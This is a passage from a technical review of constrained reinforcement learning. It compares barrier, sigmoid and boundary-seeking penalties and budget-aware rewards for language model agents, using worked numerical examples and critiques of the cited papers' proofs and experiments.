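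Several of the wins are weak. On four of the seven, the 95% interval for P2BPO's cost extends above 25. On PointButton1, the plain multiplier earned a higher reward, 4.2, and exceeded the limit by only 1. On CarButton1, only one other method met the limit, and the winning reward was negative. On Humanoid Run, every method ended with zero cost, so the differences in reward reflect how well each method learned to run and provide little evidence of how it handled a limit.

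IPO broke the limit on seven of the eight tasks, a poor result for a method whose barrier is meant to keep the policy within it. Dey and colleagues object that IPO assumes the first policy already meets the limit. A robot that starts over the limit, or exceeds it once, depends on whatever recovery rule the programmer added. IPO's high rewards in this table are therefore not evidence that logarithmic barriers are good at finding reward.

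### Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, repair the logarithmic barrier by continuing it in a straight line. Its slope is

$$\varphi_\tau'(x) = \begin{cases} 1/(\tau \times \text{margin}) & \text{if the margin is at least } 1/\tau^2,\\ \tau & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With the default $\tau = 20$, the penalty becomes linear at a margin of 0.0025, where both formulas have a slope of 20. The weight therefore changes without a jump and never exceeds 20. It is also defined when the policy breaks the limit, so training can start from an unsafe policy.

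Taken literally, the paper's objective makes these weights stronger than they look, because it measures reward as an average advantage per step and cost as a total. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this makes the penalty 100 times as strong relative to total discounted reward. At a margin of 10, the weight is then 0.5 rather than 0.005, which is enough to slow the policy down well before the limit.

Lagrangian methods can also apply a penalty within the limit, because a lagging multiplier can still be positive there, whereas the barrier's weight depends only on the present margin. Yang and colleagues contrast the two approaches, but their description of Lagrangian methods as applying no penalty within the limit isn't quite right.

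A penalty near the limit might also discourage the agent from exploring there, where the best policy usually is. The method therefore adds an intrinsic reward, a bonus that the algorithm itself generates. The bonus is larger for actions with a large effect on cost relative to the margin, and a sigmoid gate reduces it when the cost is far from the limit. Yang and colleagues intend the bonus to promote behaviour that stays within the limit. However, the formula uses the absolute size of the effect, so an action that raises cost gets the same bonus as one that lowers it by the same amount. In their 2025 preprint, they state that the bonus applies only when the policy is moving towards lower cost, but neither version's formula contains that condition.

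The theory has gaps. The bound on the difference from the constrained optimum is $m/\tau$ plus a term for the bonus. With one limit ($m = 1$) and $\tau = 20$, the first term is 0.05, but the second is roughly a fixed fraction of the objective's largest value, and raising $\tau$ doesn't shrink it. Another claimed result is that the method's total violation is always below that of Lagrangian methods, by a gap that grows without bound. This can't be true in general, because a Lagrangian run that never breaks the limit has a total violation of zero, and no method can have less. The proof compares lower bounds on each method's improvement per update, then uses the difference between those bounds as the difference in actual cost.

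The experiments are more persuasive. Yang and colleagues trained four simulated robots under speed limits, using six seeds, and set each cost limit at half the cost of an agent trained without a cost limit.

| Robot (limit) | Proactive method, reward (cost) | Best rival within the limit | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (250) | 1,342 (239) | 1,150 (249) | 1,096 (247) |
| Walker (333) | 3,572 (313) | 2,785 (295) | 3,138 (344) |
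| Ant (465) | 3,752 (449) | 3,469 (460) | 3,966 (505) |
| HalfCheetah (450) | 3,747 (432) | 3,373 (449) | 3,835 (476) |

The proactive method earned 8% to 28% more reward than the best rival that met the limit. IPO earned more than the proactive method on Ant and HalfCheetah, but only by breaking the limit on both.

The most useful comparison for steadiness is with TRPO plus a multiplier. TRPO is a policy gradient algorithm that restricts how far each update may move the policy, and the proactive method uses the same kind of restriction. On HalfCheetah, the 95% interval for final cost was ±294 with the multiplier and ±16 with the barrier. On Ant, it was ±110 with the multiplier and ±8 with the barrier. Part of the difference may come from the bonus or from a weak baseline, since the preprint lists a cap of 2 on the multiplier. The preprint reports that the best scale for the bonus varied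 between tasks and even between random seeds, so Yang and colleagues tuned it for each setting.

They also tried other shapes in place of their barrier and found the original the most stable. An inverse barrier performed so poorly that they left out its results. The quadratic alternative, $\tau x^2$, has a negative slope inside the limit, so it rewards the policy for raising its cost there. The comparison with it therefore shows little about penalties that start early.

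### Do early penalties cost reward?

*CSPO* repeats the common complaint that penalty methods, without careful tuning, make the policy too cautious or let it keep breaking the limit. The three-route case with $d = 1$, where the best possible reward is 13, shows how much caution each penalty shape produces. The penalties below are fixed, and the last, CELU, comes from a method discussed next.

| Penalty | Average cost | Average reward |
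|---|---|---|
| Ramp with slope 10 | 1 | 13 |
| 10 × softplus, $\beta = 1$ | 0.15 | 10.46 |
| 10 × softplus, $\beta = 10$ | 0.92 | 12.75 |
| Logarithmic barrier, $t = 1$ | 0.67 | 12 |
| Logarithmic barrier, $t = 20$ | 0.98 | 12.95 |
| 10 × CELU, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.40 | 11.19 |
| 10 × CELU, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.88 | 12.64 |

The complaint is correct for a fixed penalty and a perfectly trained policy. Every early penalty here reduces the reward, and the gentler ones reduce it more. The ramp doesn't reduce the reward, but its weight jumps at the limit.

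*CSPO* avoids the loss by adding a correction to the usual multiplier only after the policy breaks the limit. The correction is proportional to the excess divided by the squared length of the cost gradient, so it is weaker where the cost is steeper. Inside the limit it is zero, which leaves the solutions of the original problem unchanged but means the correction can't help until the policy has broken the limit.

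Dey and colleagues address this with the adaptive factor, which starts low and grows only with violations, and with a binary search for a reasonable $\beta$. The adaptive factor works in the three-route case, where a factor of 10 would fall towards 6 while the cost stayed below the limit, restoring the lost reward. Yang and colleagues rely on a large $\tau$. They tried four values and found that both reward and cost rose with $\tau$, as we would expect if a larger $\tau$ lets the policy settle closer to the limit.

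*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) rewards the agent for staying inside the limit, but tapers the reward to keep it from outweighing the task. A fixed reward for every unit of unused cost could do that. In the paper's example, a robot must reach a rock across a pond, and with too much incentive to avoid the water, it never gets there. The paper uses a curve called CELU, which equals $x$ outside the limit and $\alpha(e^{x/\alpha}-1)$ inside. Its slope is 1 at the limit and fades to zero deeper inside, and the total incentive can't exceed $\alpha$.

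Hazra and colleagues prove that the trained policy solves the original problem whenever the factor multiplying the penalty is at least as large as the optimal multiplier. This is the standard condition for a ramp. The table suggests that it doesn't carry over exactly to CELU, because the robot still stops short with a factor of 10, well above the optimal multiplier of 3. They acknowledge that their approximation may reduce the optimal reward, and they give a separate bound on the error.

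Experiments by Hazra and colleagues show a trade-off between earning reward and keeping to the limit. They used a limit of 25 throughout but chose $\alpha$ separately for each group of tasks. With $\alpha = 1.0$ on the Bullet Safety Gym tasks, the method kept to the limit better than its rivals on all but one task but earned slightly less reward. With $\alpha = 0.1$ on navigation tasks, it sometimes earned much more reward but often broke the limit. At this smaller value, the slope of the penalty one unit inside the limit is only 0.00005, so the curve is nearly a ramp unless the code rescales the costs. Hazra and colleagues criticise both IPO and P3O for penalising only after a violation. This is true of P3O's ramp but not of IPO, whose barrier has a positive slope everywhere inside the limit.

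In practice, starting the penalty early seems to lose less reward than competing methods lose in other ways. P2BPO earned more reward than P3O on all eight tasks, although its penalty starts earlier. P3O also relies on a large penalty factor, whereas P2BPO's factor adapts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty's shape. The proactive method left 4% to 6% of the limit unused on the four speed tasks and 11% on two tasks where a robot drives in circles, and still earned the most reward among the methods that met the limit. A competing method whose cost swings around the limit can average close to $d$ and still have learned less.

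The unused margin can also help after training. When Yang and colleagues tested their trained agents on ten new random seeds, the average cost rose from 239 to 252.5 on Hopper, where the limit was 250, and from 448 to 465.9 on Ant, where the limit was 465. Both ended slightly over the limit. If training had ended exactly at the limit, a similar rise would have put both robots further over it.

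## How can reward and cost be weighted by the distance to the limit?

The penalties in the last section change the weight on cost indirectly, through their slope. A designer can also set the relative weight of reward and cost directly, as a continuous function of the margin. As the policy nears the limit, updates then put less weight on increasing reward and more on reducing cost. The cost oscillates again if the function is too steep, and settles some way from the limit if it is too gentle.

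### From a step to a curve

With $m = d - J_c$ for the margin, the update direction is

$$w(m)\,g_r - \bigl(1 - w(m)\bigr)\,g_c,$$

where the weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1. CRPO's hard switch is the case where $w$ jumps from 0 to 1 when the policy comes back within the limit, and the slack band that Gu and colleagues introduced splits this jump into two. The sigmoid has no jump at all:

$$w(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m/\tau}}.$$

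Here $\tau$ has the same units as cost and sets the width of the transition. With a limit of 25, the weights on reward are:

| Expected cost | Step | Sigmoid, $\tau = 0.4$ | Sigmoid, $\tau = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 24 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| 24.9 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 25.1 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 26 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| 29 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

Dividing the update by $w$ gives $g_r - \lambda g_c$, with $\lambda = (1-w)/w$. For the sigmoid this is $\lambda = e^{-m/\tau}$, so the rule is a multiplier method whose multiplier is 1 at the limit and grows exponentially beyond it. Unlike the multiplier of Yu and colleagues, this one depends only on the margin, not on how individual runs differ. The original update doesn't get longer as $\lambda$ grows, as it would with an exponential penalty, because the two weights always add to 1.

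### Where the cost settles

The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. It uses the robot from the oscillation example, where a full reward update adds $a = 2$ to the expected cost and a full cost update removes $b = 3$.

With weight $w$, an update changes the cost by $aw - b(1-w)$. This is zero when $w = b/(a+b)$, which is 0.6 here. The sigmoid has that value at a margin of

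$$m^* = \tau \ln\frac{b}{a}.$$

For $\tau = 2$ the margin is 0.81, so the cost can hold steady at 24.19. Whether it gets there depends on how steep the sigmoid is. Near this point, each update multiplies a small error in the margin by

$$1 - \frac{ab}{(a+b)\,\tau} = 1 - \frac{1.2}{\tau}.$$

The error shrinks only if this factor is between −1 and 1, which requires $\tau$ to be above 0.6.

| $\tau$ | Steady cost | Factor | What the cost does |
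|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 24.84 | −2 | Never settles; alternates between about 23.6 and 25.5 |
| 1 | 24.59 | −0.2 | Settles after slight overshoots |
| 2 | 24.19 | 0.4 | Settles without overshooting |
| 10 | 20.95 | 0.88 | Settles slowly, 4 below the limit |

At $\tau = 0.4$ the swing is less than half the hard switch's swing of 4, but the cost exceeds the limit after every second update. Halving the step size halves both $a$ and $b$, which leaves the steady cost unchanged and lowers the smallest stable $\tau$ to 0.3. Smaller steps therefore allow a sharper weight.

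The robot settles within its limit only because its cost updates are stronger than its reward updates, so centring a smooth weight on the limit does not by itself guarantee that the limit is met. If $a$ were 3 and $b$ were 2, the same sigmoid with $\tau = 2$ would hold the cost above the limit, at 25.81. Multiplying every reward by 10 would raise $a$ from 2 to 20 and move the steady cost to 28.8.

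Scaling both gradients to the same length removes this dependence on units. The ratio $a/b$ is then the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which can't exceed 1, so any steady margin is zero or positive. A designer could also shift the centre of the sigmoid by $-\tau\ln(b/a)$ to place the steady cost exactly at the limit. But $a$ and $b$ change during training, so the shift would have to change with them.

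### Soft switching in constrained optimisation

Most direct tests of such weights come from optimisation outside reinforcement learning. *Optimization via First-Order Switching Methods* studies the sigmoid rule with a sharpness $\beta$ equal to $1/\tau$. It shows that in continuous time, the hard switch may not define a path for the parameters, because the direction jumps at the boundary. The sigmoid version defines exactly one path if the functions are smooth enough.

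The robot calculation has only one variable, the cost, which can only move up or down. With several parameters, however, the path can circle, because the weighted direction is generally not the gradient of any function and can turn the parameters around a point as well as pull them towards it. This turning gets stronger as $\beta$ grows and as the parameters approach the boundary. On random quadratic problems with ten variables, both the objective and the constraint oscillated near the boundary, and a larger $\beta$ made the oscillation worse. This agrees with the robot calculation, although part of the cause is different.

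In a comparison on the same kind of problem, each method used the constant step size that worked best for it. The soft switch with $\beta = 1$ converged faster and more smoothly, because the hard switch needed smaller steps to avoid large oscillations. In power-law fits, the error in the objective fell like $t^{-4.5}$ with the soft switch and $t^{-1.8}$ with the hard one, where $t$ is the number of updates.

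The convergence proof for the soft switch covers a straight ramp, not the sigmoid. Along this ramp, the weight on the constraint rises from 0 to 1 as the violation grows from half the tolerance to the full tolerance, so a small tolerance forces a steep ramp. The paper describes this requirement as very pessimistic, and its gentle setting of $\beta = 1$ worked well in the experiments.

*Switching Gradient Methods for Constrained Federated Optimization* (Upadhyay, Moon and Hashemi, 2025) compares the ramp with a hard switch in federated learning, where many devices train one model without pooling their data. Ten simulated devices learned to classify breast cancer samples. They had to minimise the loss on one class while keeping the loss on the other below 0.1. In 100 rounds of training, the hard switch broke the constraint in 32 rounds and the ramp in 7.7, averaged across three seeds.

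This difference is large, but smoothness may not explain all of it. At the sharpness used, the ramp starts to act at a loss of 0.08, while the hard switch acts only at 0.1. A hard switch at 0.09 might have avoided many of the same violations, but the experiment doesn't include one.

### When the margin is only an estimate

Noise in the margin also affects a smooth weight. Averaging 25 runs gave the robot's cost estimate a standard error of 4. With $\tau = 2$ and the true cost at its steady value of 24.19, an error of 4 moves the weight on reward to 0.17 if the estimate is too high, or to 0.92 if it is too low. Successive updates therefore still differ almost as much as under a hard switch, even though the curve is smooth. With $\tau = 10$, the same errors move the weight only between 0.50 and 0.69, but the cost settles at about 21.

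A better estimate avoids this compromise. In *Variance Reduction for Stochastic Switching in Functionally Constrained Federated Optimization*, Upadhyay, Moon and colleagues (2026) analyse a hard switch that relies on a noisy estimate of the constraint. If each round uses a fresh estimate from a fixed number of samples, their error bound contains a term that doesn't shrink, however long training lasts. They consider two ways to carry information from one round to the next.

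The simpler estimator is a running average that gives the newest estimate a weight such as 0.2. For the robot, this cuts the standard error from 4 to 1.3 if the policy stays the same. But if the cost rises by 2 per update, the average ends up 8 below the current cost, and this delay makes a multiplier overshoot. The other estimator, STORM, removes the lag by evaluating the old and new parameters on the same samples and adding the difference between the two results to its previous estimate before averaging.

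For convex problems, the bound shrinks in proportion to $K^{-1/3}$ after $K$ rounds with STORM, and $K^{-1/4}$ with the running average. Tracking also did better than fresh estimates in the experiments, which include a deep reinforcement learning task. Reusing samples is harder in reinforcement learning, because changing the policy changes which runs occur. The same estimators could be used with a sigmoid, although the theorems don't cover that combination.

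### Safety Modulated Policy Optimization

Zhang and Guo apply a weight at every step of a run instead of once per update. Their method, Safety Modulated Policy Optimization (SMPO), smooths the step rule described earlier, which gives a large negative reward once the forecast total $C$ exceeds $d$. $C$ is the cost so far plus the safety critic's forecast, and SMPO multiplies the reward by

$$f(C) = \frac{B^d}{B^d-1}\left[1 - B^{\,C-d}\right],$$

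where the base $B$ is a constant above 1. The factor in front makes the weight exactly 1 when $C = 0$. The weight is 0 at the limit and negative beyond it. Zhang and Guo use a base of 3 and a limit of 25. A base of 1.1 shows what a gentler curve would look like:

| Forecast total cost | Weight, base 3 | Weight, base 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| 22 | 0.96 | 0.27 |
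| 24 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 26 | −2 | −0.11 |
| 30 | −242 | −0.67 |

With base 3, almost all of the change inside the limit happens between 22 and 25, so the smooth function still acts almost as a switch. Zhang and Guo intend this because they want to stay close to the step rule. Base 1.1 spreads the change out, but it removes more than half of the reward at a forecast of 20 and makes the penalty at 30 smaller than the ordinary reward. If the robot's reward were proportional to its forecast cost, the weighted reward would be highest at a cost of about 22 with base 3 and 15.5 with base 1.1.

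The exponential can also become extreme. A run that has already had 50 near-collisions gets a weight of about −847 billion. The method caps the critic's forecast at $d$, partly to avoid overflow, but it doesn't cap the cost so far. If the software rescales rewards or advantages within a batch, as is common, one such step could make the others negligible.

#### Negative rewards reverse the penalty

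The weight works as intended only when the reward is positive. Suppose the robot earns 1 for a step towards the doorstep and loses 1 for a step away. At a forecast total of 26, where the weight is −2, a step towards the doorstep scores −2 and a step away scores +2. At 30, a step away scores +242. The robot would learn to move away from the doorstep whether or not that is safer. A step with zero reward gets no penalty, even if it causes a near-collision.

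The problem also occurs inside the limit. SMPO differentiates the weight as well as the policy, which adds the term $R\,f'(C)\,\nabla_\theta Q^c$ to the update, where $R$ is the step's reward and $Q^c$ is the critic's cost forecast. Because $f'$ is negative, this term lowers the forecast cost when the reward is positive and raises it when the reward is negative. With base 3, the effect is already noticeable at a total cost of 24, where $f' = -0.37$.

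Zhang and Guo say that the weight multiplies the "original positive reward", so they do state the assumption that rewards are positive. The step rule they started from doesn't need this assumption, because it replaces the reward instead of multiplying it. Adding a large enough constant to every reward would make them all positive, but the weight would multiply that constant too, so the size of the constant would affect how cautious the robot becomes.

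#### How far ahead the critic looks

The argument for SMPO is that it reacts to costs before they occur, whereas ordinary reward shaping reacts to costs that have already occurred. The critic determines how much warning SMPO gives. Suppose the robot has 0.05 near-collisions per step, or 50 in a run of 1,000 steps. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Zhang and Guo use, the critic should forecast 5 near-collisions for most of the run, since it mainly covers the next 100 steps.

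The critic's training also includes a penalty of 0.1 times the square of the forecast, meant to prevent overestimation. If the target is held fixed and the fit is exact, each fit sets the forecast to the target divided by 1.1. Because the target includes the forecast for the next step, the reductions compound until the forecast is 0.45 instead of 5 and covers only about 10 steps.

On this literal reading, the robot's forecast total reaches 22 around step 430 and 25 around step 490. The weight stays near 1 for over two fifths of the run, then falls to zero within 60 steps, although the robot was on course from the start to reach twice the limit.

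#### What the experiments found

Zhang and Guo tested SMPO on six Safety Gym tasks with a cost limit of 25, using three runs of 10 million steps each. In training, the limit started at 50 and fell steadily to 25 over the first 1.5 million steps, so that the robot could explore before the penalty became strict. SMPO's average cost stayed close to the limit on all six tasks. It earned more reward than both CPQ, a method that stops value updates in potentially unsafe situations, and PPO with a multiplier. Ordinary PPO and CPO went well over the limit.

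The results are published as curves, without final figures. CPQ was developed for learning from stored data, so Zhang and Guo had to modify it to train online. The comparison doesn't include hard switches, PID control or the original step rule, so it doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing.

The ablations show that the slope matters. Without the gradient through the safety critic, reward rose much more slowly and varied more between runs. When training started with the final limit of 25, reward was lower early in training on one task and throughout on a harder one. Removing the penalty on the critic's forecast lowered reward for much of training, although the final level was similar.

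Zhang and Guo tried bases of 2, 3 and 4. The larger bases kept closer to the limit and earned slightly less reward. At a forecast of 24 the three weights are 0.50, 0.67 and 0.75, which would favour the larger bases if the policy never crossed the limit. At 28 they are −7, −26 and −63, so the difference in results probably comes from how severely each base penalises steps beyond the limit. Zhang and Guo did not try a base as gentle as 1.1, so a gradual version remains untested.

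### Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient

The sigmoid settles away from the limit because its weight must do two jobs, holding back the reward gradient's push on cost and correcting the margin. Fan and colleagues separate them in their algorithm, Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient (BSPG). It first projects the reward gradient as PCRPO does, removing the part that changes cost. What remains is the tangential part, $g_r^{\perp}$. BSPG then adds a normal part, which points straight up or down the cost gradient and is proportional to the residual $\delta = J_c - d$, the margin with its sign reversed:

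$$g_{\text{up}} = g_r^{\perp} - \eta\,\delta\,\frac{g_c}{\|g_c\|}.$$

The coefficient $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. The formula omits a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Collecting the terms gives $g_{\text{up}} = g_r - \lambda g_c$, with an implied multiplier of

$$\lambda = \frac{\langle g_r, g_c\rangle}{\|g_c\|^2} + \frac{\eta\,\delta}{\|g_c\|}.$$

With the gradients held fixed, $\lambda$ is linear in the margin. It doesn't depend on a running total, so the correction adds no lag.

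Suppose the policy has two parameters, where the first makes the robot drive faster past pedestrians and the second improves its choice of streets. Let $g_r = (2, 1)$, $g_c = (1, 0)$ and $\eta = 0.1$. The tangential part is $(0, 1)$, and with a limit of 25 and a step size of 1, the first-order changes are:

| Cost | Residual | Implied $\lambda$ | Update | Change in reward | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
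| 20 | −5 | 1.5 | (0.5, 1) | +2 | +0.5 |
| 25 | 0 | 2 | (0, 1) | +1 | 0 |
| 30 | 5 | 2.5 | (−0.5, 1) | 0 | −0.5 |

The robot keeps improving its choice of streets in all three cases, and only its speed near pedestrians depends on the margin. Each update closes a tenth of the gap to the limit, so the cost approaches 25 without a permanent offset. BSPG can still react too sharply. If $\eta$ were above 2 in this example, each correction would be more than twice the error, and the cost would swing further past the limit with each update.

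Fan and colleagues prove that the residual converges to zero from either side if the gradients are exact, the steps shrink suitably, and the cost gradient never becomes too short. With a fixed number of updates $T$ and a constant step size chosen for $T$, the bound on the average squared residual shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving the bound on the typical residual takes about 16 times as many updates.

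The theorem doesn't cover the practical version, which builds on PPO, clips the residual and scales both gradients to unit length. This scaling changes the balance between the two gradients. At a residual of 5, the update in the example becomes $(-0.5, 0.45)$, and reward falls by 0.55 instead of staying the same.

The practical version must also estimate the residual. It adds the cost critic's average forecast at the start of a run to the average cost in the batch, then subtracts both the limit and the critic's average forecast over all visited states. Fan and colleagues call this a heuristic and point out that the averages cover different states. Read literally, the formula can give a wrong estimate even with a perfect critic. If the true cost is 25 but the average forecast over visited states is 35, perhaps because the crowded streets come late in the run, the estimated cost is 15, and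 the algorithm would then push the robot over the limit.

### Does it push a safe policy towards the limit?

An obvious objection to BSPG is that it makes safe policies less safe, which it does by design. In the example, it moves a policy with a cost of 20 towards 25. Ordinary reward updates would do the same more quickly, since the plain reward gradient $(2, 1)$ raises cost by 2, compared with 0.5 under BSPG. Near the limit, BSPG approaches more gently than CRPO does.

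The difference appears further inside the limit. At a cost of zero, the implied multiplier is −0.5 and the update is $(2.5, 1)$, which raises cost faster than the reward gradient alone would. A negative multiplier in effect rewards the robot for near-collisions. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that $\lambda$ can be negative away from the solution.

This is more harmful when reward and cost don't conflict. Suppose near-collisions delay the robot, so that $g_r = (-2, 1)$. A plain reward update would then raise reward by 5 and cut cost by 2. At a cost of 15, BSPG's update is $(1, 1)$, which lowers reward by 1 and raises cost by 1. Fan and colleagues claim a local gain from using up the margin only when $\langle g_r, g_c\rangle$ is positive, but the algorithm doesn't check this condition.

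The same problem can affect the final policy. Of the three routes A, B and C, C has the highest reward, 20, at a cost of 5. If we add a reckless route with a reward of 12 and a cost of 10, and set the limit at 6, the best policy always takes C, and its cost is below the limit. The theorem that places the best policy on the limit doesn't apply, because it requires every unconstrained optimum to break the limit. An algorithm that aims for a cost of exactly 6 would take the reckless route on one run in five, which lowers the average reward to 18.4 and causes more harm than always taking C.

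Keeping the implied multiplier at or above zero would be a simple fix. This restores the plain reward update in the delayed-robot example and stops rewarding the robot for taking the reckless route in the four-route example. The residual would then no longer have to reach zero, so the convergence theorem would need changing.

Standard multiplier methods already have this guard, since their multiplier cannot fall below zero. They can still let a policy use its whole cost allowance. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) tested an agent crossing a grid in which a fifth of the squares are lava. When the method combined advantages rather than rewards, the multipliers adapted so that the rates of constraint violations rose towards their thresholds. Reward drives that rise, whereas BSPG's normal part raises cost whether or not this increases reward. *CSPO* is also one-sided, because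 its extra correction vanishes inside the limit.

Even where reward and cost do conflict, holding a policy exactly at the limit leaves no margin for increases in cost, such as the one the proactive method's agents showed on new seeds. If the cost fluctuates evenly around the limit of 25, it will be over the limit about half the time. The designer could set BSPG's target to 22 instead, but the policy would then earn somewhat less reward.

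The evidence so far comes from one task, SafetyPointGoal1, in which a point robot visits a series of goals. Fan and colleagues compared BSPG with CRPO and with ESPO, the band method from Gu and colleagues that varies its sample size. BSPG earned the highest reward and kept its cost near the limit, while the costs of the other two settled well below it. Fan and colleagues plot learning curves but don't report final values or the number of seeds. They say the results don't imply a general ranking across environments.

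ESPO's result fits the earlier calculation, in which joint updates let the cost drift to the lower edge of the band. CRPO's result is harder to explain, because CRPO optimises only reward whenever its cost is within the limit. Its cost updates may have been much stronger than its reward updates, or its reward updates may have stopped raising cost. The comparison leaves out multiplier methods, one of which came close to the same limit on a similar task in the Safety-Gymnasium tests.

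The main measure in the experiment is the absolute difference between the cost and the limit. With a limit of 25, policies with costs of 24 and 26 therefore score the same. This is suitable for testing whether BSPG brings the cost close to the limit, but a safety comparison should also include how often each method's cost exceeded it.

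## How do step and gradual penalties change an agent that sees its remaining budget?

An agent that sees its remaining budget can learn from either a step or a gradual penalty to spend more carefully as the budget runs down. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of teaching language model agents to stay within a budget. A sigmoid penalty for overspending most often gave the highest success within budget, while a fixed return of −1 for any overspending generally kept agents within budget most reliably. On average, though, giving zero reward for an overspent run did about as well as the best gradual penalties.

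### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Suppose the limit of 25 near-collisions applies to every run of the delivery robot. At the last busy street, a shortcut earns 5 extra reward and causes 4 near-collisions, while a detour earns no extra reward and causes no near-collisions. When the robot reaches the street, it has already had 10 near-collisions on half of the runs and 22 on the other half. A policy that sees only the street can't tell these cases apart. If it always takes the shortcut, it breaks the limit on half of the runs, and if it always takes the detour, it earns no extra reward. A policy that also sees the remaining budget takes the shortcut with 15 left and the detour with 3 left. It earns an average of 2.5 extra reward per run and never breaks the limit.

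If the limit applied only to average cost, seeing its remaining budget would not help the robot. Altman's theorem on policies with memory implies that a robot that took the shortcut at random on half of its runs would have the same average reward and cost as one that used this information.

To make the budget visible, the designer adds it to the state. If $b_t$ is the remaining budget at step $t$ and $\kappa(a_t)$ is the cost of the action taken there, then

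$$b_{t+1} = b_t - \kappa(a_t),$$

and the policy chooses its action from the pair $(s_t, b_t)$. The total cost of a run then depends on the present state and what happens next, so ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can handle a limit on each run.

Lamb and colleagues take this construction from 2019 work on budgeted Markov decision processes. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, by Jiang, Mai and colleagues, describes two further methods from 2022 that add the accumulated cost to the state, one during training and the other for limits that must hold with probability 1. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use a related method that adds the current multiplier to the state instead of the budget.

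Jiang and colleagues use the augmented state to penalise only the runs that exceed the limit. They consider two versions. The first charges $\lambda$ times the run's whole cost as soon as the total passes the limit, and the second charges $\lambda$ times the excess. With a limit of 25 and $\lambda = 0.1$, the robot would pay:

| Near-collisions in the run | Charge on the whole cost | Charge on the excess |
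|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 26 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 5 | 2.5 |

With the step penalty, a large enough $\lambda$ guarantees that the best policy meets the limit on average cost, but that policy may not earn the most reward possible under the limit. With the ramp penalty, the best policy earns the most reward possible under a limit on the average excess. The designer can't set that limit directly, because it depends on $\lambda$, and it approaches zero as $\lambda$ grows.

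Their worked example also shows that the agent's behaviour can still jump. Two routes earn 8 at a cost of 5, a third earns 3 at a cost of 3, and the limit on average cost is 4. The agent must take each route with a probability of at least 10%. It switches to the third route once $\lambda$ reaches 1.1 if the penalty applies only to runs over the limit, or 2.6 under a Lagrangian penalty, which applies to every run. In both cases it then takes the third route on 80% of runs and earns an average of 4. Taking that route on half of the runs would also meet the limit and would earn 5.5, but neither penalty produces this split.

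### The rewards that Lamb and colleagues compared

The agents in this comparison are versions of the language model Qwen3.5 with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. Most of the tasks come from AppWorld, where an agent does digital chores by writing Python code that calls simulated apps. The budget limits the tokens (pieces of text) that the agent generates, its calls to the apps, or its steps, where a step is one block of code. The rest come from BabyAI, a grid world described in text, where the budget limits turns.

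After every turn, the environment shows the agent its remaining budget. During training, each run gets a budget chosen at random from six options, which range from 10 to 29 steps for the larger model in AppWorld. Lamb and colleagues train a separate policy for each combination of model, environment and resource, but each policy has to handle all six budgets.

Let $R$ be 1 if a run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let $u$ be the run's spending divided by its budget. The overspend, $(u-1)_+$, is zero when the run stays within budget, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The last three columns give the return of a successful run that spends 99%, 101% or 150% of its budget.

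| Reward | Return | 99% | 101% | 150% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero gate | $R$ if $u \le 1$, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 gate | $R$ if $u \le 1$, otherwise −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Linear penalty | $R - \frac12\min(1,(u-1)_+)$ | 1 | 0.995 | 0.75 |
| Sigmoid penalty | $R + 1 - 2\sigma(2(u-1)_+)$ | 1 | 0.990 | 0.538 |
| Exponential decay | $R\,e^{-2(u-1)_+}$ | 1 | 0.980 | 0.368 |
| Linear from the start | $R - \min(1, u/2)$ | 0.505 | 0.495 | 0.25 |
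| Sigmoid from the start | $R - \sigma(2(u-1))$ | 0.505 | 0.495 | 0.269 |
| Learned step | $R$ if $u \le 1$, otherwise $R-\Lambda$ | 1 | $1-\Lambda$ | $1-\Lambda$ |
| Learned step plus linear | Linear penalty, minus $\Lambda$ if $u > 1$ | 1 | $0.995-\Lambda$ | $0.75-\Lambda$ |

The multiplier $\Lambda$ is learned separately for each budget and rises when the agent overspends on more than 5% of its runs at that budget. With one multiplier for all budgets, the agent could overspend often on tight budgets and offset this by rarely overspending on generous ones. $\Lambda$ can't exceed 1 for the learned step or ½ for the mixture, so a success that overspends never ranks below a failure within budget.

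The tenth method cuts off each training run when it reaches its budget. The eleventh objective is a baseline that rewards only success and ignores spending.

These rewards encourage different behaviour when an agent is almost out of budget. Suppose an agent with a budget of 10 steps can stop now and fail, or take 12 steps in total for a 30% chance of success. Stopping is worth 0 under the first four rewards. Continuing is worth 0 with the zero gate, −1 with the −1 gate, 0.2 with the linear penalty and 0.1 with the sigmoid. Both gradual penalties therefore make going over budget worth more than stopping in this example.

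If success needed 15 steps, continuing would still be worth 0.05 under the linear penalty, but −0.16 under the sigmoid. The linear penalty never exceeds ½, so any chance of success above 50% makes continuing worthwhile, however far the agent goes over budget. The sigmoid penalty is twice as steep just past the budget and approaches 1, so it differs from the linear penalty in strength as well as shape.

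### Why a step can still train the agent

The gates in this comparison guide gradient training because they apply to single runs, unlike the earlier step penalty on average cost. With the −1 gate, the average return is the probability of succeeding within budget minus the probability of overspending. Both probabilities change smoothly as training adjusts the policy, so the average return has a useful gradient even though the return of a single run jumps.

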